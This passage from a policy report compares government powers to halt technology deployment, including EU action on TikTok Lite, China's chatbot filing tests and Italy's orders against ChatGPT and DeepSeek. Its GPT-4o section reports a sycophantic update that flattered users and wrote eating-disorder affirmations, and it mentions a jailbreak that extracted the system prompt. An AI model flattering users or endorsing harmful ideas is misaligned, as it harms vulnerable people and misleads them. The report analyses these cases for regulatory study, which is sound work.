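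A ban on publishing AI research would face an even stricter test. The government would have to show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information. Even a justified ban is ineffective once enough people have a copy, and the same problem applies to AI models with open weights.

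### Publish first, remove on notice

No board of censors could read every post on the internet, and lawmakers never seriously tried to create one. A 1996 US law protects websites from most liability for what their users post. A 1998 US law protects hosts from copyright liability if they promptly remove material after the owner complains. The user who posted it can object, and the host then restores the material unless the owner sues. Since 2000, European law has protected hosts that act quickly once they know about illegal content. Under these laws, the platform decides first, and a court gets involved only if somebody sues.

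The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, applies this method to intimate images posted without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. Its criminal ban on publishing such images took effect at once, and platforms had a year to prepare for their own duties, according to *Take It Down Act*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

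A platform that hosts users' content must now offer a clear way to request removal. The request has to identify the image and state in good faith that the person shown did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

The 48 hours begin with a valid request, but the response lag also includes the time before the victim finds the image, which could be months. An altered copy may need a new request. Two days is still very fast compared with the other powers described so far. The platform can act this quickly because it doesn't have to assess a whole product and the harm is easy to recognise once somebody reports it.

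Requiring fast removal leads to wrongful removals. If a platform thinks there is only a 1% chance that a request is genuine, and each ignored request counts as one violation, ignoring it carries an expected penalty of about $531, while removing the image costs almost nothing. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and it lacks the objection procedure in the copyright law. A sensible platform will therefore remove almost anything it is asked to. That may be acceptable for intimate images, because removing a lawful picture by mistake usually does far less damage than leaving an abusive one up, but the same incentives would be dangerous for political speech.

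There is still little evidence from the period since May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platform duties. It has published guidance and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* reported that it also sent warning letters. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) says that the agency was monitoring platforms and investigating violations. These actions don't show how often platforms meet the deadline. The FTC suggests that platforms give every request a tracking number, which would at least make it possible to measure this.

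### What Europe requires before a launch

The European Union's Digital Services Act deals with both individual pieces of content, such as an image, and features that harm people through their design, which removing content does not fix. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

In the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) published, Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before they deploy any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include illegal content, harm to elections, and serious effects on users' physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

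The company decides whether a new feature is important enough to need an assessment, carries it out, and may launch without waiting for a response from the European Commission, so this is not prior approval. It resembles self-certification, except that the company must send the Commission its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

Article 70 lets the Commission order emergency interim measures if it has opened proceedings, there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users, and a breach appears likely at first sight. Each order lasts for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover (about 22 days of revenue) and daily penalties.

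The need for a breach leaves a smaller gap in regulators' powers here than in European telecoms law, because the duties to assess and reduce risk are so broad that a serious new harm will usually involve a breach of one of them. That breadth also makes the duties vague, so a platform can't easily tell in advance how much assessment is enough.

### TikTok Lite: suspended in a week

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users could earn points by watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. TikTok told ABC News that only adults could earn rewards, for at most an hour of viewing a day, and that it capped rewards at about one euro a day (*TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*).

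The Commission worried that the scheme would be addictive, especially for children who got past the age check. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the risk assessment (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*), but TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, gave TikTok until the next day to produce the assessment, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards throughout the EU (European Commission, 2024). TikTok had until 24 April to argue against the suspension. The Commission could have ordered it the next day, for 60 days, heise online's *DSA* reported.

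TikTok itself suspended the rewards on 24 April. It later offered to withdraw them from the EU permanently and not to launch any other programme that would get around the withdrawal. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) announced on 5 August, 105 days after the proceedings opened, that these commitments were binding under Article 71. If TikTok broke them, the Commission could fine it for the breach without having to prove that the rewards were harmful.

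The Commission could act this quickly because TikTok had a modest duty to assess the feature's risks before release. The Commission only had to show that TikTok had launched a risky feature and could not produce the assessment. Showing that the rewards had made anyone addicted would have taken months of data and a long argument about what addiction means.

TikTok's main app provides a useful comparison, because the company, the regulator and the law are the same.

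| | TikTok Lite rewards | TikTok's main app |
|---|---|---|
| Proceedings opened | 22 April 2024 | 19 February 2024 |
| Features in dispute | A new reward scheme in two countries | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations |
| Suspected failure | No assessment before launch | An inadequate assessment and weak safeguards |
| First result | Suspension after 2 days | Preliminary findings on addictive design after 718 days |
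| Later result | Binding withdrawal after 105 days | More preliminary findings in July and November 2026 |

The European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) almost two years after opening the case, and further argument follows a preliminary finding. The November findings concern "rabbit holes", in which the app keeps recommending similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image. According to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), these findings also rest on Articles 34 and 35.

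Part of the difference is that the Commission could establish in a few days that an assessment was missing, but needed years to argue that an assessment was bad. The next platform with a reward scheme will probably learn from this and file some assessment before launch, and the Commission will then have to dispute its quality.

TikTok also lost little by giving up the rewards, which were new and which few Europeans had come to rely on. It has a much stronger reason to defend infinite scroll and recommendations, because hundreds of millions of people use the app for them. Similarly, keeping Huawei's equipment out of a network was much cheaper than removing it.

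It is unclear whether stopping the rewards was right. The Commission closed the case without deciding whether TikTok had broken the law, and the suspension ended the only European experiment that could have shown how people responded to the scheme. If the rewards were harmless, stopping them was a mistake, though the loss was small, at a euro a day. The stop is also permanent unless the Commission reopens the case, whereas ESMA's bans on binary options expired unless the regulator reviewed the evidence again.

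More recent fines suggest that a poor assessment can eventually be expensive too. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million, mainly over its assessment of the risks from illegal products, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*. In July it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce similar risks. Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, doubts that fines alone will change how platforms work. He wants specific design changes and independent monitoring of their effects, such as by the monitoring trustee that AliExpress accepted in 2025.

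The threat of suspension has been useful to the Commission without its needing to issue a formal order. The Commission used the same threat against X in 2026 over image editing by the chatbot Grok, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*.

### A crisis power that leaves the choice to the platform

Article 36 covers crises that no single platform caused, such as a war or an epidemic. A crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in a significant part of the EU. The Commission may then require large platforms to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, counter any contribution, and report back. It can do this only if the board of national regulators recommends it.

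The platform chooses the measures. The Commission can tell it to reconsider measures that don't work, but Article 36 doesn't let the Commission order the removal of a particular post. The Commission can require only what is strictly necessary, for at most three months with an extension of up to three more, and it must publish its decision.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine prompted the Commission to propose this power late in the negotiations, in 2022. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU*, a statement by a digital rights group and its partners, warned that it would allow far-reaching restrictions on free expression for millions of people. The time limit and the platform's choice of measures only partly address that objection, because a platform facing a possible fine during a war is likely to choose whatever it believes the Commission wants.

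The power does not appear to have been used yet. In November 2025 the Commission was still preparing a protocol for incidents and crises, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. A government that waits for a crisis before deciding who should contact whom loses much of the speed an emergency power is meant to provide.

As a last resort, the Commission can ask the national regulator to seek a court order that temporarily blocks access to the service. Article 82 of the Act allows this if a serious breach continues after the Commission has used its other powers.

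### When a request becomes a threat

TikTok stopped its rewards before the Commission had ordered anything. Officials in many countries get results without issuing an order, and in cases about speech, American courts have tried to define when this becomes unlawful.

The leading case is Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the source of the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints that the Court applied in Freedman two years later. Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles on official paper. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police also had the lists. A police officer then visited the distributor in the case to ask what he had done, and the distributor withdrew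 the books.

Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). The commission had no formal power, but the Court reasoned that people don't lightly ignore veiled threats from officials. The commission's system was in one respect worse than Maryland's film licensing, which at least let exhibitors appeal against a refusal. The publishers had received no notice or hearing, and no judge had looked at the books.

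The Court applied the rule again in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The association said she had also privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that, if the association's allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment.

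An official may criticise a group, try to persuade others to avoid it, and punish real violations of insurance law, but she may not threaten a company with her official powers to suppress someone else's views. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges weigh four factors, none of which is decisive alone: how the official worded the message, whether she had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences.

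Although the association won on the legal principle, an appeals court dismissed its claim for damages against Vullo in 2025, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for her to know that she was breaking it.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms. Platforms had begun to remove such posts before much of the pressure, and had their own reasons to do so, so the users could not trace particular removals to particular officials. They also could not show that official pressure was likely to get their posts removed again. The dissenting judges thought that at least one user had standing and that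 the pressure was unconstitutional.

Informal pressure often harms someone other than the person who received it. Rhode Island's publishers could sue because the commission had put its demands in writing and the distributor explained in court why he had obeyed. Most pressure leaves weaker evidence. The company that receives it could sue more easily, but the same regulator will still oversee it next year, and it may care less about one user's posts than about its next licence. Brito's complaint that agency threats escape the courts is strongest in such cases.

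These cases also protect only against pressure to suppress speech. If officials asked an AI developer to hold back a model for security reasons, the developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing the model is expression, and would then face the uncertainty about weights. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed a model at the US government's request, but did so under protest, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). A company that complies with a request has no order to appeal, whereas TikTok could have challenged a formal suspension in the EU's courts.

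## China: registration before launch, with intervention kept in reserve

Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots to have their output tested before release. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had cleared the process. An American law requiring such a test would probably raise First Amendment problems.

### A register that became a licence

The Chinese scheme grew out of rules for recommendation algorithms. From March 2022, companies had to file any algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people with the state and assess its safety (Xie, Ren and Zhou, *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*, 2026). In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) applied the same idea to chatbots in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence opinion in this way must register it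 and pass a security assessment before release. The standards in Article 4 include upholding "core socialist values", avoiding discrimination and respecting people's rights (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

China's registration requirement is in practice approval before release, though on paper it is only a filing. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for an American free-market think tank, argues that the register began as a light requirement that applied after launch, and that regulators then began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. Zhang and colleagues are far more sympathetic to the Chinese rules, but they also describe an assessment that a provider must pass before launch.

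A provider applies through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing nationally. An app that only calls a model already on the register needs just a local registration. In both cases, the app must display the name and number of the model it uses. By 31 October 2026, the register held 1,245 filed services, and local offices had registered another 955 apps, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026). At the end of 2025, the register held 748 services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

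Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by guiding companies one at a time (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). It isn't clear whether the two months include the time a company spends preparing its tests. In the earlier worked example, shortening approval from three months to two would lower the break-even point for a later withdrawal from nine months to six.

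The CAC's notice doesn't include the number of applications refused or abandoned, so outsiders can't tell how often the process stops good or bad services.

### How the test works

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, first set out the detailed test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. A later national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, keeps the test's main numbers and took effect on 1 November 2025. It appears in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China.

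| What the provider tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest random sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of listed risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items checked by people, 10% of all data by software | At least 96% and 98% acceptable |

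The 2024 document split the software check into two, one using keywords and one using a classification model, each with its own sample of 1,000. In both versions, the provider should update its question banks at least monthly.

The answers must avoid 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, including inciting subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

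A model can't pass by refusing everything political. The test includes questions the model should answer, and these must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. The design is sensible in one respect, because it measures both harmful answers and needless refusals. It also pushes developers to train models that talk about Chinese politics in an acceptable way.

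The provider writes the questions, draws the sample and marks the answers, or pays an outside assessor to do so. TC260 requires at least three signatures on an in-house report, including the legal representative's, though one person may sign in two roles. The provider can state in the report that the service doesn't meet some requirements, if it explains why and describes a plan. This resembles American carmakers' self-certification, except that the provider must then wait for an official, who has discretion to approve or refuse.

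### What a model can pass with

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, and all unacceptable answers count equally. The standard requires at least 20 questions about content that endangers someone's physical or mental health. If a provider includes only 20 in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten, and the model could fail all of them and lose only about one percentage point.

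The 17 risks involving political content and discrimination are tested more heavily. The main bank must contain at least 50 questions on each, and the refusal test covers them again.

A sample of 1,000 is also far too small to catch most of the rare failures described earlier. Questions written to provoke failures are more likely to catch them, but a model could give one terrible answer and still pass, because the pass mark allows 100 bad answers.

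The test also covers what a model writes, not what it does. An agent that deletes a customer's files or spends their money can do harm without producing a prohibited sentence. The general provisions of TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI help with malware and biological or chemical weapons. TC260-003 set no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard has no equivalent chapter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security, and do less to prevent catastrophes.

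Providers mostly handle changes after registration themselves. They must have a procedure for repeating their own assessment after "important" updates, a term the standard leaves undefined. More than 1,100 services were on the register at the start of September 2026, and the CAC reported one changed filing over the next two months. Some new versions may have been registered as new filings, so the count of changes could be too low. Still, AI companies change their models often, and most changes probably never reach the regulator. Some extensions are filed, such as Apple's November 2026 filing for its Apple Intelligence service on tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by Yicai in *133 Generative AI Services Completed Filing in September and October* (2026), but a new kind of device is much easier to notice than a change in a model's behaviour.

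### Summonses, corrections and app stores

China's regulators often intervene after launch. They summon managers to explain themselves, order corrections, and run campaigns against a whole class of problems at once. In April 2026 the CAC started a campaign called "Clear and Bright: Rectifying Disorder in AI Applications". Its first phase targeted weak safety filters, poisoned training data, missing labels on AI-generated content, and services that had skipped filing or registration.

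By early July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *CAC Carries Out First Phase of Campaign on AI Applications* (2026). They had also removed more than 1,300 AI goods from sale and taken down nine open-source datasets. Guangdong officials combined technical patrols with human review, site visits and summonses. Zhejiang officials required specific changes, such as better judgement of a sentence's meaning and frequent retesting.

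A summons is the kind of informal intervention that Wu defended, but a company that receives one is less free to ignore it than Madison River was, because the regulator that issued it also handles the company's next filing.

App stores do much of the enforcement. Huawei's app store added a special check for generative AI filings and content labels. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also set entry rules for developers and retest samples of the apps already listed. This helps the state reach small developers who would ignore official letters. It works less well for open-weight models, which people can run without an app store.

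### Four apps with masked names

The campaign's second phase included a case similar to that of the companion apps discussed in the first section. The CAC found pornographic and other material harmful to minors on several platforms, four of which it listed with parts of their names blanked out. The material was in the cover pictures and profiles of AI agents, apparently chatbot characters, and in the conversations they generated. Regulators first asked for corrections, then used warnings, fines, removal from stores or closure against operators that refused, as Xinhua reported in *CAC Carries Out Second Phase of Campaign on AI Applications* (2026).

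Asking for a correction first lowers the risk of a wrongful stop, since an operator with a fixable fault can keep its service running. But children may keep seeing the material in the meantime. The notice gives no dates, so readers can't tell how long they did. It also doesn't match penalties to products or mention whether anyone appealed. It covers the whole case in a few lines, far less than the SEC published about Knight Capital.

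The most important missing fact is whether these services had filed. Pornography is on the list of 31 risks, so the test should have sampled it. The operators may never have filed, which would point to weak enforcement. They may have passed before somebody added the characters, in which case a test of the underlying model would have missed the pictures and profiles. Or the models may have produced such material rarely enough to stay under the 10% allowance. Either of these last two explanations would point to limits of the test itself.

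In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued measures on human-like interactive services, which cover this kind of product. The measures, which took effect in July, require safety management through deployment, operation, upgrades and termination, according to GMT8 Press's *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). Covering upgrades and termination is an improvement on testing only before launch, particularly for people who have grown attached to a companion that the company then changes or closes. One such service was among the 133 that completed filing in September and October.

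### Plans for an AI emergency

Chinese leaders have also begun to plan for AI failures on the scale of a natural disaster. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases, and two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues trace how this reached AI companies. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They follow the phases of China's general emergency law:

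- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

The guidelines recommend that providers automatically monitor a model's inputs and outputs in real time, which would help with harms that the filing test can't cover. A separate, non-binding TC260 framework lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks, neither of which the filing test measures.

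Zhang and colleagues would close that gap with compulsory "frontier safety policies". A developer would state in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result counts as a warning, and what it will do if a model exceeds the threshold. Parts of this already exist in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but it did not publish the results. A government-affiliated institute tested 15 code-writing models and rated two of them high-risk. China evidently has people who can run such tests, but the filing process doesn't require the tests.

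The proposal concentrates on the first two phases, an approach it compares to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. That leaves open who could order a dangerous model shut down, on what evidence and how fast. Other countries share this weakness, since Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of 40 instruments from several jurisdictions. The CAC can already close a service, but the campaign used closure against operators that had refused to clean up their content, and an emergency would leave no time to ask for changes and wait for a refusal.

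### Early warning or political control

On a favourable reading, the Chinese system makes companies look for problems before release and specifies which ones. A small developer can build on a filed model and register locally instead of repeating the whole process. The system added nearly 500 services in ten months, which would be unlikely if it existed mainly to keep companies out.

Public pass marks provide only limited certainty, because officials can hold an application until they are satisfied. The text of the 2025 standard went online two months after it was issued. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has criticised such delays and questions how closely companies follow the standards while racing to release new models.

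Loesel reads the same system as a veto over what AI products may say. He offers little evidence from China and uses it mainly to warn US policymakers, because he expects any approval power in Washington to attract political demands over time. The test itself supports his reading better than his article does, since a regulator concerned mainly with public safety would be unlikely to require at least 50 questions on subversion of state power and 20 on people's health.

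The claim that registration favours firms close to the state is harder to check. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which gives these companies some advantage in meeting it. Beijing, which offers the individual guidance, had 325 filed services by 28 October 2026, about a quarter of the national total (Qianlong, *Beijing Adds Six Filed Generative AI Services*, 2026). But many AI companies are based there anyway, and Apple's place on the register is evidence that registration isn't limited to insiders. Large firms probably do benefit, if only because they can afford staff to build question banks. Checking whether political connections help further would require data on refusals and waiting times by company, which the CAC's notices don't give.

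The 14,000 products in the campaign's first phase are more than six times the 2,200 filed services and registered apps that existed at the end of October. Most must have been either products that never went through the approval process or agents running inside services that had. Much of the intervention therefore enforces the approval requirement, and its heavy use does not prove that approval has failed. A country adopting the same design would have to expect similar enforcement work.

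In return, approval speeds up part of this work. An app store can spot a missing filing number in minutes, much as the European Commission could act on TikTok's missing risk assessment within days. But someone still has to find out how an app that has a number affects its users.

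## Chatbot harms found after release: GPT-4o, Italy's orders and Grok

In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users and endorse harmful ideas. OpenAI's tests had missed this, and the company needed about three days to find out how the update was affecting users.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, sycophantic. The model tried to please users whether or not they were right, and besides flattering them, it encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case that Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

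OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

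Before the launch, OpenAI had run several kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
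| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document has an entire section on it. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good scores and a few experts' unease. It relied on the scores and later called this the wrong decision.

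The trial with users could not easily detect this fault, because the trial measured whether people were pleased, and a model that pleases people will do well on that measure. A larger trial would mostly have measured the same approval more precisely.

### The rollback, day by day

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to release the update, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and feedback. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong.
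- Late on Sunday night, they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This removed much of the harm.
- On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.
- On Tuesday 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported.

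OpenAI therefore took about three days to make the first fix and five to make the full one. It could move this fast because it ran every copy of the model and had kept a version that worked. Five days is still a long time for a service with 500 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not estimate in either statement how many people acted on bad advice.

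Outsiders had trouble following the repair. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its hidden instructions, and compared them with the later ones to see what OpenAI had changed. Outsiders should be able to check a fix without having to jailbreak the model.

### Whether an outside approver would have caught it

An approver who relied on OpenAI's own results would probably have let the GPT-4o update through. An approver with a separate list of tests might have caught the sycophancy, since it was a known fault and the Model Spec gave a standard to test against. Within days of the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, which suggests that it could have run such tests before releasing the update. Sycophancy was therefore not a deployment-only risk as this report uses the term.

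The larger difficulty is that an approver might never have seen the update, which OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle and did not announce in advance. As with Knight Capital's trading software, a regulator that approved GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024 would have done so before the model had this fault.

Requiring approval for every update instead would delay releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Beijing officials report that an average filing takes two months, so those five updates would have spent a total of ten months waiting for approval. The rule would also need an exception for urgent repairs, or OpenAI could not have changed the system prompt on Sunday night.

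OpenAI responded by tightening its internal approval process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and test scores are good. It also planned an extra test phase with volunteers and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. The changes are sensible, and the first would have stopped the April update if OpenAI had followed it. But they are promises by the company that made the mistake, and no authority was responsible for checking that it kept them.

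### Italy's stop order against ChatGPT

Two years earlier, Italy had stopped ChatGPT for about four weeks. On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the fault from the press and opened an inquiry, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

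On 30 March its president issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order was made under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer without processing what its user types, so the order effectively closed the service in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users.

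The leak prompted the inquiry, but the order's grounds went well beyond it. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four:

- OpenAI did not tell people how it collected and used their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

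An official could have found the first and last of these on the day ChatGPT launched, 30 November 2022, by reading the website and opening an account. No one acted until four months later, after a leak. Once the Garante started looking, it took ten days to act.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to respond. The president had issued the order alone, so it would have lapsed unless the full four-member board confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April and confirmed the order on 8 April.

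Three days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet the first seven, grouped in the first four rows below, before the service could return.

| Deadline | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Publish a notice about its use of personal data and show it to users before they register |
| 30 April | Let people object to the use of their data for training, and have false information about them corrected or, if that was impossible, erased |
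| 30 April | Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" |
| 30 April | Ask Italian users their age and turn away minors |
| 15 May | Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for verifying ages, to start by 30 September |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven orders, and ChatGPT returned that day, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). Some of the fixes were weak. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and offered a form and an email address in the meantime. Its age check relied on the date of birth the user typed, and let in teenagers who said a parent had agreed.

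Progress was harder after ChatGPT returned to Italy. For the information campaign, OpenAI gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante objected strongly three days later, the two sides were still arguing in June, and the campaign became one of the grounds for the later fine. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree quickly while Italians couldn't use ChatGPT, but the Garante gave up most of that leverage when it let the service return with two conditions still unmet.

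Whether the stop was necessary is debatable. A month without the product led to small remedies, namely notices, forms and an age question, which the Garante could have ordered with a deadline while the service stayed up. Other European authorities investigated ChatGPT without stopping it, but none had published a final decision on its launch by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same paper credits the Italian stop with real changes to the product within weeks. The order therefore seems to have worked well in making OpenAI negotiate, though it was probably not a proportionate response to the leak.

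### The fine that did not survive

The investigation continued for another year and a half. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The same court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Tribunale di Roma (2026) gives the reasons.

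The judge decided the case on jurisdiction, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main office. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary. The Garante had lawfully begun its case three weeks earlier, but the court held that it should have sent the file to Ireland after that recognition. The Garante had sent only the part about violations it considered still in progress and kept the part about those already over, a distinction for which the judge saw no legal basis.

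Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority can take up the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) assumes that it will. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because Ireland had no connection with OpenAI's conduct before the subsidiary existed. If that is right, a company could launch a product, break the law everywhere in Europe, and then prevent any authority from acting on its early conduct by opening an office.

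This problem affects emergency powers less. The court noted that Article 66 still allows any national authority to take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. The stop order of March 2023 came within ten days and led to changes in the product, while the fine took 19 months and was then overturned. This record suggests that quick, temporary orders work better, but only against companies that want to keep their Italian customers.

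### DeepSeek and the limits of withdrawal

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its release in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two companies behind it how they used personal data. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. The Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" (Garante Privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) and on 30 January barred the companies from processing Italians' data, with immediate effect.

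The DeepSeek order took two days instead of ten. It was also harsher, because it imposed a "definitive" limit although the investigation had just begun, and it listed no conditions for DeepSeek's return. The Garante found that the privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English, that DeepSeek stored data in China without the required safeguards, and that it had not appointed a representative in the EU.

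But the order affected less of the product. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records what officials found when they checked that day.

| Way of using DeepSeek | Position on 30 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| App from the Apple and Google stores | Already gone, because the companies had removed it |
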